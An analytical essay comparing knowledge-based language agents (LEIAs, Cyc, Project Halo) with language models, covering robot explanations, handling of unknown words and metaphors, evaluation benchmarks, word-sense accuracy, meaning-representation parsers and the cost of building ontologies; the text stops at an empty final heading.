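If long records overwhelm people, a language model could shorten them. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for a robot arm that inspects the metal cases of computer drives. The robot and a human operator inspect a tray of 12 cases together, and the robot leaves a case to the operator when its confidence is too low.

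The ontology records how long each run took, how many inspections it needed and how often the robot was in doubt. Rules then determine which of two runs was faster or used fewer resources. The system also labels each run as typical or atypical. For each of the three properties, it finds the narrowest range that contains at least 68% of the runs, here 13 of 18. A run is typical only if it falls within all three ranges.

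An existing algorithm retrieves the differences between two runs and describes them in awkward prose ("is cheaper plan than and is shorter plan than"). A language model, gpt-oss:20b, then rewrites the text, with instructions to make it shorter and simpler while keeping the meaning. The researchers compared all 153 pairs of runs at three levels of detail. Higher readability scores mean easier text.

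| Level of detail | Words before | Words after | Readability before | Readability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 19 | 87 | 86 |
| 2 | 742 | 105 | 68 | 81 |
| 3 | 1,789 | 132 | 48 | 85 |

Listening to the explanation at the highest level would take 55 seconds instead of 12 minutes. The worst rewrite had 941 words and a readability score of −147, but the next worst scored 56.

It is less certain that the short versions are still true. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues checked meaning by comparing how often each word appears in the two texts, ignoring very common words, and found an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.87. This measure ignores word order, so "The first plan is cheaper than the second" and "The second plan is cheaper than the first" would get a perfect score even though they can't both be true.

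A language model that cuts 1,789 words to 132 may be choosing which facts to keep as well as how to word them, although the ontology is supposed to select the content. A LEIA's language model has less freedom because it picks from sentences the agent has already composed. A program could check the rewritten text against the ontology's statements, at least for numbers and comparisons, and reject versions that reverse or omit something important.

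All 18 runs involved the same operator, and the evaluation used only automatic measures. Nobody tested whether readers understood the explanations or made better decisions with them, and Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues leave experiments with users to future work. The results with novices in Minecraft are some reason to expect that short text would help.

### A study of the LEIA panels

A direct test could use the ship scenario, with mechanics and trainees as separate groups, since experience made such a difference in Minecraft. Participants would repair simulated engines with the robot and decide at each step whether to accept its suggestion, question it or stop it. The robot would behave identically for everyone, and only the display would differ:

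- no explanation
- a one-line status, with the full trace on request
- all four panels
- fluent English "thoughts" that a language model wrote without access to the robot's record

The invented thoughts serve as a placebo. If they raised trust as much as the real panels, the panels' faithfulness would explain little of their effect on trust.

The robot would usually be right, but some runs would contain a fault: the misreading of "new", the missing coolant or the thermostat's marker on a valve. As in the invented example above, the main measure would be how often people accept correct suggestions minus how often they accept wrong ones. Trust ratings and the time taken would be secondary measures.

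If 40% of participants caught a given fault without panels and 60% caught it with them, such a study would need about 95 people in each of those two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It is hard to recruit that many mechanics, but giving each person several faults would reduce the number needed.

The panels should help most with the misreading of "new" and least with the misplaced marker, where they may even make people more confident. Their effect is hardest to predict for the missing coolant, because the robot's short list could either prompt trainees to look for a third cause or discourage them from looking.

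## How much language and perception can be represented

The panels can display only what the agent has represented. Daniel may use a word that isn't among the roughly 30,000 senses in a LEIA's lexicon, or point at an object for which the ontology has no concept. The agent then has to infer the meaning from the rest of the input, ask him, or give up. Language models rarely face this problem in this form, because they break unfamiliar words into familiar pieces and produce some answer to almost any input. The main concern with them is how often that answer is right.

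### A sentence with an unknown word

*Treating Unexpected Input in Incremental Semantic Analysis* (McShane, Blissett and Nirenburg, 2017) describes how OntoSem2, the language analyser for LEIAs at the time, processes the sentence "A brooze was sleeping in the park". The lexicon has every word in the sentence except "brooze".

1. Stanford CoreNLP labels "brooze" as a noun, and the agent assumes that the label is correct.
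2. A noun can refer to an object, an event or a property, so the agent creates three temporary senses, one for each.
3. "Sleep" maps to the concept SLEEP, and the grammar of the sentence makes the brooze its EXPERIENCER.
4. In the ontology, only an ANIMAL can be the EXPERIENCER of SLEEP. The agent therefore drops the event and the property, and narrows the object to an ANIMAL.

The resulting TMR is as follows:

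| Instance | Property | Value |
|---|---|---|
| SLEEP-1 | EXPERIENCER | ANIMAL-1 |
| SLEEP-1 | LOCATION | PARK-1 |
| SLEEP-1 | TIME | before find-anchor-time |
| ASPECT-1 | PHASE | CONTINUE |
| ASPECT-1 | SCOPE | SLEEP-1 |

ASPECT-1 means that the sleeping was in progress. The agent also stores a note that it had to recover from an unknown word, so it can later read about broozes or ask somebody. A person would conclude much the same from this sentence. (ANIMAL evidently includes people here, since the same ontology requires an ANIMAL as the subject of "beg", so a brooze could be a toddler.)

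Other sentences give the agent less information about an unknown word. It concludes from "Jane was eating kuzdra with a knife" that kuzdra is either a DRUG or an INGESTIBLE. It learns from "a wugly police officer" only that "wugly" is some PROPERTY that police officers can have. In "The truck bloophed the tree", the truck can't be the AGENT because it is inanimate, and the tree is already the THEME, so the truck becomes the INSTRUMENT of an unspecified EVENT.

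These inferences assume that the speaker uses the known words in the way the ontology expects. Given "A Chromebook was sleeping on the desk", an agent that knew neither "Chromebook" nor the computing sense of "sleep" would conclude that an animal was on the desk. An inspector would still know where to look for the error because of the note about the unknown word.

A new sense of a known word is more dangerous because it may not trigger a note, as when the lexicon has only the military sense of "operation". McShane and colleagues have a method for one kind of new sense, where the lexicon lists the word only as a different part of speech. For example, an agent reading "A large radiator was heating the room" may find only the noun "heat" in its lexicon, described as a high TEMPERATURE. The agent infers that the verb describes a change, and builds a CHANGE-EVENT in which the room is warmer afterwards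 than before.

Grammar also limited what OntoSem2 could analyze. A sentence had to fit a mid-sized grammar or be close enough for the agent to repair, and the agent could recover from only one unknown word per sentence. It could remove interjections such as "uh" and repeated sequences of up to five words. It could also accept a wrong preposition, as in "abide with the treaty", if the lexicon listed the expression, the other words met its constraints on meaning, and the researchers had listed "by" and "with" as a pair that people swap. If the parser still failed, the analysis of meaning failed too. Ordinary speech often has several of these problems at once, as in the paper's example of a student's account of blacksmithing, which consists mostly of false starts.

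### Idioms and metaphors

The words of an idiom don't determine its meaning, so somebody has to enter that meaning in the lexicon. *Extra-Specific Multiword Expressions for Language-Endowed Intelligent Agents* (McShane and Nirenburg, 2016) gives the entry for taking someone by surprise. It maps the phrase to SURPRISE and marks "by" and "surprise" as having no separate meaning. If the subject is an event, as in "His arrival took me by surprise", a routine records the arrival as the cause of the surprise rather than as its AGENT.

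The lexicon stores conventional metaphors in the same way. Reuver gives an example from McShane and Nirenburg's 2021 book, where "running out of steam" is represented as a person experiencing FATIGUE with an intensity above 0.8. McShane and Nirenburg argue that most metaphors are conventional, so storing them is reasonable. However, this doesn't help the agent interpret a new metaphor. If Daniel says that the engine has a fever, the agent might use the ontology to detect that engines can't have fevers, but that alone wouldn't be enough for it to infer OVERHEAT.

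Even when a metaphor is stored, the agent must decide whether the words are meant literally. For sentences like "I'm going to kill him!", McShane and Nirenburg suggest that the agent search its stored TMRs of past inputs and prefer whichever reading has been more common. They suggest using the same store to interpret "She put some hay down beside the horse". The ontology can't rule out a pommel horse, but the word "hay" has probably occurred with the animal before.

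Frequency is a sensible default, and people seem to use it too, but it has two weaknesses. The agent would count its own past mistakes as evidence, and the rare literal reading may be the one that matters most, as with a real threat to kill. Exaggeration poses a similar problem. "Grandma drinks 20 cups of tea a day" yields a valid TMR containing the number 20, and the agent must understand how people talk to know not to take the number literally.

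### What the tests of LEIAs measured

McShane and colleagues tried their recovery methods on 22 short sentences, including "The wug slept" and "They booted him out from the club". OntoSem2 produced at least one candidate TMR for each. This shows that the methods worked in software, but the researchers chose the sentences, and the result doesn't show how often the agent would rank the correct candidate first.

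The 2021 book *Linguistics for the Age of AI* reports more extensive evaluations. Reuver counts six tests of single phenomena, including noun compounds and missing verb phrases, and two of whole sentences. *Nominal Compound Interpretation by Intelligent Agents* (2014) describes the group's work on compounds in enough detail to show what a score on such a test means.

Compounds are hard to interpret because the speaker leaves out the relation between the nouns. "Bass fishing" has at least four readings if "bass" can be a fish or an instrument and "fishing" can be the sport or a search for something. Under a stored pattern, a kind of FISH followed by "fishing" means an attempt to catch that fish, which determines the meaning of both words and the relation between them in one step. The evaluation measured how often such default readings were correct.

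The researchers used the lexicon to generate 53 million possible compounds and searched for them in *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1987. They kept only sentences that the parser handled without errors and in which it recognised the compound. The compound had to consist of exactly two nouns and contain no proper name. OntoAgent also had to process the sentence without technical failures and have the verb and its arguments in its lexicon. This left 72% of the examples, 935 in all. A graduate student judged the results, and a senior developer checked some of them.

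| How the agent interpreted the compound | Different compounds | Correct | Wrong | Left ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lexicon lists the whole compound, such as "phone call" | 32 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| One noun is listed and the other must be of a certain kind | 100 | 66 | 10 | 24 |
| Both nouns must be of certain kinds | 28 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| A listed phrase such as "chain of X" supplies the relation | 15 | 10 | 3 | 1 |

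(The last row's results add up to 14, not 15, in the original.)

Overall, the agent got 122 of 175 compounds right, or 70%. Excluding the compounds that somebody had already entered whole, it got 90 of 143 right, or 63%. These percentages measure precision, meaning how often the agent is right when one of its patterns applies. They don't measure coverage, because the test included only compounds that the lexicon could generate.

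The score also counts each compound once, however often it occurs. The researchers argue that the agent deserves no extra credit for getting "supermarket chain" right 16 times or extra blame for getting "market share" wrong 125 times. That is fair when judging a pattern, but a user who asked the agent to read the newspaper would meet the "market share" error 125 times, which is more than an eighth of the 935 examples. The error is also easy to fix. The researchers concluded that in the vast majority of the wrong cases, the compound should have had its own entry.

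The agent deliberately tries to resolve only some missing verb phrases, such as the one in "She can go to Hawaii but he can't". *Detection and Resolution of Verb Phrase Ellipsis* (McShane and Babkin, 2016) describes ViPER, a system that relies on clues such as parallel structure in the two halves of a sentence. It is based on the idea that some cases can be resolved with high confidence before anyone has built an agent that fully understands language. An agent that can identify which cases it can handle is useful because it can ask about the others. But its accuracy on the cases it attempts again measures only precision.

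The two tests of whole sentences come closest to measuring coverage. In these tests, the agent analysed English sentences using every stage of processing except reasoning about the situation. According to Reuver, the evaluation was qualitative, and the book reports that "quite a number" of the meaning representations were correct, which is too vague to be much help in planning a system such as a repair robot.

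### The dispute over benchmarks

Reuver, a computational linguist, praises the book's knowledge of linguistics and finds it convincing on how complex everyday language is. The main complaint in the review concerns comparison. The book doesn't discuss the neural methods that had brought large improvements on many of the same tasks, and it cites little work from after 2016. Its evaluations also have no test set on which several annotators have agreed, which makes it difficult to tell whether a LEIA does better or worse than similar systems. (Reuver also objects that the book describes agents in combat without discussing the ethics.)

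McShane and Nirenburg anticipate the criticism about comparison. As Reuver summarises their argument, conventional benchmarks score a system on separate tasks, such as labelling parts of speech, and these scores don't translate into real-world performance. They prefer to test particular phenomena and then analyse the errors closely. McShane and colleagues add that formal evaluation takes time away from development, and that a score on one kind of text wouldn't carry over to another, because unexpected input varies so much between genres.

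A system could choose the correct sense of every word in "Daniel asked the robot to fetch the thermostat" and still get wrong who was supposed to fetch it. The researchers learned from error analysis that missing entries caused most of the failures with compounds, which they could not have learned from the 70% figure alone.

But the argument supports better benchmarks rather than none. If results vary by genre, researchers can report them for several genres. AMR researchers have already been scoring the meaning of whole sentences since 2013. Annotators write a graph for each sentence in advance, and a program compares it with the system's output. A similar set for TMRs would be expensive, but even a few hundred randomly chosen sentences would show how often a LEIA produces a complete and correct analysis. Evaluators who judge a TMR without first writing down what the sentence means are more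 lenient, because a plausible TMR may look right to them.

The book cites the computational linguist Jerry Hobbs's warning that demonstrations may "dazzle observers for the wrong reasons". The same caution applies to the ship and lost-keys scenarios.

Tests of single phenomena can also be formal. *Natural Language Processing RELIES on Linguistics* (Opitz, Wein and Schneider, 2025) describes an experiment that used test sets built around particular linguistic features to check the automatic measures researchers use to score machine translation. Most of the measures failed to appropriately penalise translations that reversed a negation. McShane and Nirenburg favour this kind of targeted test, but here the test set is fixed, so anyone can repeat the test with another system.

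*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) argues that researchers have put too much emphasis on testing whether language models follow rules, given how naturally the models produce and respond to ordinary language. It cites a survey of 79 researchers in language processing, of whom 87% thought that language models were not compositional enough, meaning not good enough at building the meaning of a whole from its parts, and 39% thought that explicit symbolic rules were required. A test that checks whether a system reaches the right conclusion, whatever its internal method, would be fair to both language models and symbolic systems.

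### How well language models choose word senses

Choosing the right sense of a word is a large part of building a TMR. *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues, 2025) tested language models directly on this task. It gave them a sentence, a word in it and a list of definitions from WordNet, a large dictionary database, and asked them to pick the right definition. The scores below are for OpenAI's GPT-4o without worked examples. They are F1 scores, which are practically the same as the percentage correct when a system answers every question.

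| Test set | GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Standard English set, revised from earlier competitions | 82.3 |
| Sentences from 42 subject areas | 76.8 |
| Hard cases that earlier specialised systems all got wrong | 45.6 |
| New sentences from news sources | 84.3 |

GPT-4o could not have memorised the answers for the new sentences, and it scored slightly higher on them than on the standard set. On the standard set, it was about level with ConSeC, a system built for this task. ConSeC did better on the easier items, and GPT-4o did better on the hard cases and across subject areas.

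Some errors are plain misreadings. In one sentence, a stranger "started to cross the street", and GPT-4o chose the definition of "start" that means to jump in surprise. Meconi and colleagues conclude that language models struggle with hard cases and rare senses. Navigli, in *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?*, also finds that language models often misclassify senses other than the most common one, and that this bias toward the most common sense affects translation too. When Meconi and colleagues shuffled the definitions, the average score across models fell, and the smallest model's score fell most, so some correct answers probably came from a preference for items near the top of the list.

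WordNet's distinctions are so fine that some errors hardly matter. To see how many did, the researchers compared GPT-4o with an expert annotator on 400 items. GPT-4o made 70 errors, of which 25 were serious, while the annotator made 35, of which only two were serious. The following calculation shows what this implies for a sentence with eight ambiguous words, if errors were independent of one another:

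| | One word right | All eight right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, every error counted | 82.5% | 21% |
| Annotator, every error counted | 91.25% | 48% |
| GPT-4o, serious errors only | 93.75% | 60% |
| Annotator, serious errors only | 99.5% | 96% |

Errors aren't really independent, so the right-hand column is only a rough guide. But it supports McShane and Nirenburg's point that a system can score well on a single task and still often fail on whole sentences. That point also applies to LEIAs, which have to choose word senses before they can build a TMR. Nobody seems to have published a score for LEIAs on these sets, and a fair comparison would need some adjustment because a LEIA's lexicon divides words into different senses from WordNet's.

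Picking from a list is also an unnatural task for a language model. When GPT-4o could explain the word in its own way, an expert rated 96% of its explanations on the standard set as good. Much stronger models have appeared since GPT-4o's release in 2024, so current models probably score higher on all of these tests.

*To Reach Human-Level Intelligence, AI Systems Must Truly Understand Language* (Gallagher, 2021) quotes McShane as saying that words help people get to meanings but "you can't substitute them for their meanings", which is essentially what statistical methods do. GPT-4o's explanations are also just words, but they distinguish one sense from another well enough to satisfy an expert. However, they don't provide a structure that a planner can use.

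### How well learned parsers build whole representations

A learned parser does leave a structure behind. The usual score for AMR parsers is Smatch, which splits both graphs into single statements, finds the best way to pair up their instances and measures the overlap:

```
P = matching statements / statements in the parser's graph
R = matching statements / statements in the reference graph
Smatch = 2PR / (P + R)
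```

The graph for "A brown squirrel is eating a nut" has seven statements, not counting the one that marks its top. Four name the eating, the squirrel, the colour and the nut, and three connect them. If a parser attached "brown" to the nut instead of the squirrel, six of the seven would match, for a score of 0.86. If it reversed the roles so that the nut ate the squirrel, five would match, for a score of 0.71.

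In 2025, a Llama 3.2 language model further trained on AMR scored about 0.80 on the test sentences of AMR 3.0, compared with about 0.85 for the best specialised parsers. A score of 0.85 is close to the agreement that Banarescu and colleagues measured among human experts, but as an average it still allows about one error of the brown-nut kind in every short sentence. Errors also tend to cluster in words and senses that are rare in the training data and in references to something mentioned earlier, and a robot that fetches things depends on both.

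Uniform Meaning Representation (UMR) extends AMR to suit a wider range of languages and adds information that AMR omits, such as whether an event is complete and how certain it is. UMR parsers are newer than AMR parsers. SETUP, an English UMR parser from 2025, scored 84 and 91 out of 100 on two measures of overlap between graphs. These scores aren't comparable with the AMR results, because the graphs and measures differ. SETUP works on single sentences, whereas UMR also links events and people across a whole document.

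Neither format would give a LEIA everything it needs. An AMR parser can produce a graph for "A brooze was sleeping in the park" by using "brooze" as a label, which gives it wider coverage than a LEIA. But the graph wouldn't show that a brooze is an animal, because AMR has no ontology from which to infer it.

### From an Alexa ontology to Alexa+

Amazon tried to combine a learned parser with a large ontology in a commercial product, the Alexa voice assistant. In 2018, its researchers described the Alexa Meaning Representation Language, a graph format for users' requests. Assistants of the time usually sorted each request into a domain, such as music or weather, and then into one of that domain's intents. This worked badly for a request like "Find a restaurant near tonight's game", which involves both sport and dining. The new format used one ontology for all domains, so a single graph could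 connect the restaurant to the game.

The researchers had collected about 20,000 annotated examples in eight domains, and Amazon released a version of the representation to outside developers in 2016. This is good evidence that a shared ontology can describe a useful range of spoken requests, but it isn't evidence about open conversation, because people mostly ask voice assistants to do things the assistants already support.

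Alexa+, which Amazon announced in February 2025, interprets requests with language models, including Amazon's Nova and Anthropic's Claude. Amazon says these models direct requests to "experts", which are groups of systems, software interfaces and instructions that carry out particular kinds of task. So there is still a structured step between the words and the action, though it consists of calls to services and not necessarily of a full representation of what the user meant. Amazon doesn't appear to have explained what became of the earlier representation, so the change doesn't show that the ontology covered too little, cost too much or failed in some other way.

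### Objects without a concept

An object outside a vision system's categories poses a similar problem to an unknown word. A conventional recogniser learns a fixed list of categories and scores every image against all of them. If the list contains THERMOSTAT and VALVE but not PRESSURE-SENSOR, the recogniser will probably label a pressure sensor as one of the other two, perhaps with high confidence. It can withhold a label when every score is low, but this won't catch an unfamiliar object that looks much like a valve, because its VALVE score won't be low.

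Current vision-language models don't need such a list. Some compare an image with any phrase the user supplies by converting both into numerical vectors and measuring how similar they are. Others generate a description word by word, and might call the pressure sensor "a small brass sensor with a damaged cable" even though nobody had trained them on that specific category. This gives vision-language models a decisive advantage in naming things over any list compiled by hand. HARMONIC's printed markers don't provide this ability, since somebody has to identify each object before attaching one.

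The advantage shrinks when the name has to become part of a VMR. To use "sensor" in a plan, OntoAgent has to find a concept for it, so it is again limited by its lexicon and ontology. The recovery method for "brooze" suggests a way to reduce this limitation. The agent could create an instance of a general concept such as PHYSICAL-OBJECT, attach the model's phrase as a label, and record the object's colour, size and position, which it can represent. It could then drive around the object, point it out to Daniel or ask what it is for. It still couldn't infer that the damaged cable explains a false temperature reading, because the label doesn't provide the necessary knowledge of sensors.

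Free naming also creates a problem that a fixed list avoids. A vision-language model may call the same object a "sensor" from the front, a "brass fitting" from the side and a "valve" in poor light. A person would probably recognize these as one object, but an agent that creates a separate instance for each name would have three objects in its situation model. To avoid this, it would have to compare their positions before relying on the names. "Valve" would be the hardest error to detect because the ontology has a concept for it, so the agent would not encounter an unknown word.

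## What it costs to build and maintain the knowledge

The robot would be less likely to mistake a pressure sensor for a valve if its ontology had a concept for pressure sensors, but someone would have to write it. Researchers call this work knowledge acquisition, and its cost is a major reason most of the field moved to statistical methods. *LLMs as Knowledge Workers* (Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, 2026) describes cost as a problem for knowledge-based AI and trust as a problem for generative AI.

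### Writing a word sense, a concept and a script

Nirenburg and colleagues go through some entries that an agent would need in order to understand instructions for replacing a fuse on a ship. Claude 4.5 drafted the entries, but the method for writing them draws on decades of research.

The lexicon had nothing for "holder", as in "Insert the fuse into the holder". An acquirer, meaning whoever writes the entry, would go through roughly these steps:

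1. Work out what the sentence requires. The DESTINATION of INSERT has to be a PHYSICAL-OBJECT or a PLACE, so a holder must be one or the other.
2. Look for an existing concept. There is no HOLDER, but the lexicon links "receptacle" to CONTAINER, "socket" to ELECTRICAL-SOCKET and "bracket" to FASTENER.
3. Pick a concept that is good enough, here CONTAINER.
4. Add what the concept lacks. The new entry says that this CONTAINER is the INSTRUMENT-OF an event of the type HOLD.
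5. Record the grammar, which for "holder" is just that it is a noun.

The group prefers good-enough matches because every extra concept adds maintenance. The drawback is that this entry describes a bucket about as well as it describes a fuse holder.

"Power panel" needed a new concept. The agent had put together a meaning from the two words, a BOARD-FOR-CONSTRUCTION related to ENERGY, but the ontology treats such boards as parts of buildings and the text was about a ship. The new concept has three properties of its own:

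| Property of POWER-PANEL | Value |
|---|---|
| IS-A | DEVICE |
| HAS-OBJECT-AS-PART | DOOR, CIRCUIT-BREAKER |
| PURPOSE | DISTRIBUTE, with ELECTRICITY as its THEME |

The entry is short because it inherits everything the ontology records about DEVICE, such as that devices are typically made of metal. Inheritance saves a lot of typing, but it spreads mistakes. If a developer who is thinking of power panels adds to DEVICE that it runs on electricity, and hand-operated valves are also listed under DEVICE, the robot may ask Daniel to switch off the power before it removes a valve.

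Software can catch some of these problems. If a new entry contradicts what it inherits, the system flags it for a person to review, since it may be a legitimate exception (penguins are birds that can't fly). But the statement about electricity might not contradict anything, in which case the system wouldn't flag it. To find the problem, the developer would have to rerun old cases and notice the robot's odd request.

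Scripts take more thought. English and Nirenburg, in *OntoAgent*, describe plans as sequences of events, each with preconditions to check beforehand and effects that update the situation model afterwards. For the step "insert the fuse", an acquirer might write:

| Part of the step | Content |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | the panel has no power; the holder is empty; the robot has a fuse with the right amperage |
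| Effects | the fuse is in the holder; the robot's gripper is empty |

The instructions mention the power only once, at the start, so the acquirer has to decide whether the robot should check it again here. Steps also depend on one another. If nobody records that removing the old fuse empties the holder, the situation model will still show a fuse there, and the robot won't insert the new one.

A missing script is a bigger problem for OntoAgent than for a system that plans from scratch. English and Nirenburg designed the agents to use stored plans wherever possible, because searching for new ones is slow. An agent without a suitable plan first asks a teammate for help.

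### Forty years of Cyc

Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984, is by far the largest attempt to write down common sense by hand. His 1995 paper *CYC* reports a "person-century" of work. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, put the total at 2,000 person-years and the number of assertions in the "tens of millions". Yuxi Liu, quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), gives figures of about 30 million assertions and a cost of $200 million.

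| | 1995 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Person-years | about 100 | about 2,000 |
| Hand-written assertions | about 1 million | about 30 million |
| Assertions per person-year | about 10,000 | about 15,000 |

The later figures work out to about $7 and eight minutes per assertion, and an assertion is a very small piece of knowledge.

Lenat and Marcus explain that Cyc's ontologists found assertions by reading random pieces of text and looking for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", "its" must refer to the horse, because horses have heads and barns don't. The ontologist would then generalise this as far as possible, perhaps to "animals have heads", and add related facts, such as that an animal normally has one head and keeps it for life.

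Generalising saved the Cyc team a lot of work. Cyc would have needed about 100 million rules to cover separately the fact that a moose is not a mouse, and the same for every other pair among 10,000 common kinds of living things. The team instead connected Cyc to the Linnaean taxonomy and added one rule, that two groups don't overlap unless one belongs to the other.

Cyc also had a tool that showed ontologists existing assertions that seemed to contradict a new one. Often both were true in different contexts, such as different years, and the ontologist had to separate them. The need to keep the knowledge coherent may explain why total productivity generally fell when Cycorp, Lenat's company, tried larger teams.

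Cyc can produce arguments of a hundred steps within seconds and give the source of every fact it used. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, it searched for causal chains that could explain statistical links between patients' mutations and their diseases. One chain led from a mutation through a protein and a series of reactions to early osteoporosis. It also implied that the patient would have slightly raised vitamin D levels. This is a very good use of a readable record, because it gave researchers a prediction they could test against the patient database.

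Besides writing assertions, the Cyc team had to build the more than 1,100 specialised reasoning programs that give the system its speed. The general theorem prover could in principle have handled everything, but it timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and the team eventually switched it off. For some new applications, the team had to interview experts about how they avoided slow reasoning and then build another specialised program.

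Liu calls the Cyc project a failure. Lenat had predicted that once people had entered enough knowledge, Cyc would begin to learn by reading and running its own experiments, and Liu argues that this never happened. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Stephen Wolfram calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment" but adds that he never managed to use it himself. VentureBeat's *How LLMs could benefit from a decades long symbolic AI project* credits Cyc with several successful applications but describes its dependence on manual labour as perhaps its most important limitation. Even Lenat and Marcus concede that Cyc's knowledge is often not broad or deep enough and that ChatGPT is better at conversation.

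Liu's objection seems to me the most serious one for LEIAs. A ship robot needs far less knowledge than Cyc was meant to have, so Cyc's total cost is a poor guide to the robot's. However, Nirenburg and McShane's group expects its agents to take over much of the acquisition once they know enough, and Lenat was counting on essentially the same thing with Cyc.

### The price of a textbook page

Paul Allen's company Vulcan funded Project Halo, which began a pilot in 2002. Three teams encoded 70 pages of chemistry so that their systems could answer questions from an Advanced Placement exam, which American students take for college credit. The systems did about as well as people, but according to Semantic MediaWiki's *Project Halo*, the work cost $10,000 per page, or $700,000 in total.

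Mark Greaves, who later led the project, said one problem was that the knowledge engineers didn't know enough chemistry. The next phase aimed to let subject experts enter the knowledge themselves. By 2008, Greaves was putting the cost at $100 per page, according to Xconomy's *Vulcan's "Digital Aristotle" Moves Toward Vision of Computers that Answer Scientific Questions*. At that price, encoding a 300-page engine manual would cost $30,000 instead of $3 million.

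The two prices may not be for equally complete representations, though. *What Is Hard About Representing Biology Textbook Knowledge?* (Chaudhri, Goldenkranz and colleagues, 2011) describes the project's plan to expand from 50 pages of a biology textbook to 300. An expert represented each sentence "as best as it can be represented", and one hard problem was deciding what it means to represent a sentence. A page costs less if the expert leaves out the difficult parts, and the price per page doesn't show how much was left out.

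### What it would take to double the lexicon

The LEIA group's papers describe the contents of the lexicon in detail but don't seem to give the time needed to write each entry, so any estimate for doubling a lexicon of 25,000 senses requires assumptions. In the fuse example, nine new lexicon entries required two new concepts. At that rate, 25,000 new senses would require about 5,600 new concepts.

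| Scenario | Time per sense | Time per concept | Person-years | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc's average pace | 16 minutes | 32 minutes | 4.8 | $480,000 |
| Slower work by hand | 1 hour | 4 hours | 23.6 | $2.4 million |
| People only check drafts | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 1.7 | $170,000 |

The top row assumes that a sense is equivalent to two Cyc assertions and a concept to four. The times in the other rows are guesses. A person-year is 2,000 hours and costs $100,000. That cost is Cyc's average over four decades and is probably too low for today. The bottom row leaves out the cost of running the model that writes the drafts.

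Even $2.4 million is not much for a company that builds ships, although 24 person-years is a lot for a university laboratory. The initial cost of a larger lexicon is therefore not a convincing reason to reject the approach. A better reason is that the second 25,000 senses would mostly be rarer than the first, so they would help less. The estimate also excludes scripts and maintenance.

The only recent estimate of authoring time I would compare with these guesses is for much smaller ontologies. Based on six configurations, *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) estimates that writing one for an industrial AI system takes 4–8 hours per domain, plus one to three days of research. It also notes that poor maintenance can, for example, leave agents on the same platform with access to entirely different sets of tools without anybody knowing.

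### Agents that learn by reading and asking

LEIAs can acquire some of the knowledge themselves. In *Hybrid Machine Learning/Knowledge Base Systems Learning through Natural Language Dialogue*, Nirenburg, Krishnaswamy and McShane give the example of an agent that doesn't know the words "systemic" and "sclerosis" in the sentence "Systemic sclerosis is a multisystemic autoimmune disease of unknown origin that affects connective tissue".

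1. The agent creates temporary entries for both words, much as with "brooze". A question mark shows that it is still learning them.
2. It interprets the rest of the sentence and uses the result to create a concept for the disease.
3. It goes through the properties the concept could have and prompts a language model to write text about each.
4. It reads that text with its usual language analyser and adds what it learns to the concept.

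The agent learns from text that the language model writes. It still has to interpret each sentence in terms of its own ontology, so a developer can see what it took from the text. But if the model writes something false about a disease, the agent may interpret the sentence correctly and store the false claim.

If the agent can't continue its task without knowing the unknown word, it stops to learn it. Otherwise, it waits until it has nothing else to do. It can also learn by asking people. If Daniel told the robot that low coolant can make an engine overheat, the robot could in principle add the missing cause without a developer. It would need to record that the fact came from Daniel, because otherwise a mistaken remark could look like any other entry in the ontology.

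How well an agent can learn by reading or dialogue depends on how much it already understands. It is least likely to correctly interpret a sentence full of unknown technical terms, even though that sentence may contain the knowledge it lacks. The group has built proof-of-concept systems for both kinds of learning, but it gave the same round figures for the size of the ontology and lexicon in 2026 as in 2022.

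### Language models that draft the entries

A more direct approach is to have a language model propose the entries. *Automating Knowledge Acquisition for Content-Centric Cognitive Agents Using LLMs* (Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that does this for phrases that mean the same as a verb already in the lexicon. The system uses its language generator to turn the verb's formal meaning into example sentences. It then sends a language model a series of requests for phrases that could replace the verb, and checks their quality automatically. Given "surprise", the model might propose "take by surprise". The system marks each new entry as learned so that knowledge engineers can vet it later.

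This is a sensible place to start because the new phrase takes its meaning from an existing entry. For the same reason, the agent learns new ways to say things but nothing new about the world. Oruganti and colleagues give no accuracy figures.

In the 2026 experiment with the fuse, the language analyser found six unknown words in the instructions and two known words, "stores" and "pull", whose existing senses didn't fit. Claude 4.5 had access to the ontology, the lexicon and 1,780 checked meaning representations. It drafted nine lexicon entries and two concepts, all of which passed the automatic checks.

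An entry can pass the checks and still be wrong. Claude linked "fuse" to CIRCUIT-BREAKER, but a blown fuse needs replacing, while a person can reset a tripped circuit breaker. The entry for "fuse" adds some constraints that may capture this difference, but POWER-PANEL doesn't use them, so a text about a panel with fuses produced a concept for a panel with circuit breakers. The check on this part of the concept only tested whether a CIRCUIT-BREAKER is a PHYSICAL-OBJECT, so any other kind of physical object would also have passed.

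Nirenburg and colleagues didn't measure accuracy at scale in this experiment or compare the time it took with manual work, and they call both a priority. One of the nine entries was questionable, but nine entries are far too few to estimate an error rate.

Other recent projects don't fill this gap, but they show that language models can do much of the work. In *CompLex* (2025), language-model agents build a music lexicon by first choosing its categories, items and properties and then filling in the values. The models thus decide which distinctions the lexicon can represent, whereas people decided this for the LEIA ontology. In *Bootstrapping Cognitive Agents with a Large Language Model* (2024), a model writes general rules for kitchen tasks once, and using these rules in new environments took significantly fewer tokens than asking the model for every action.

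In *Cognitive Agent Compilation for Explicit Problem Solver Modeling* (2026), a "teacher" language model reads the record of an agent's failed attempt and edits the agent's knowledge base, and the agent tries again until it gets the right answer. This needs very little human time, but an agent can reach a right answer from wrong knowledge. Nirenburg and colleagues make the same objection to any method that judges knowledge by whether the task succeeded. The problem also limits what can be concluded from OaK's good results about ontologies written by language models, since those results measure how well the agent did, not how many of the entries were true.

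### Whether drafted entries are still transparent

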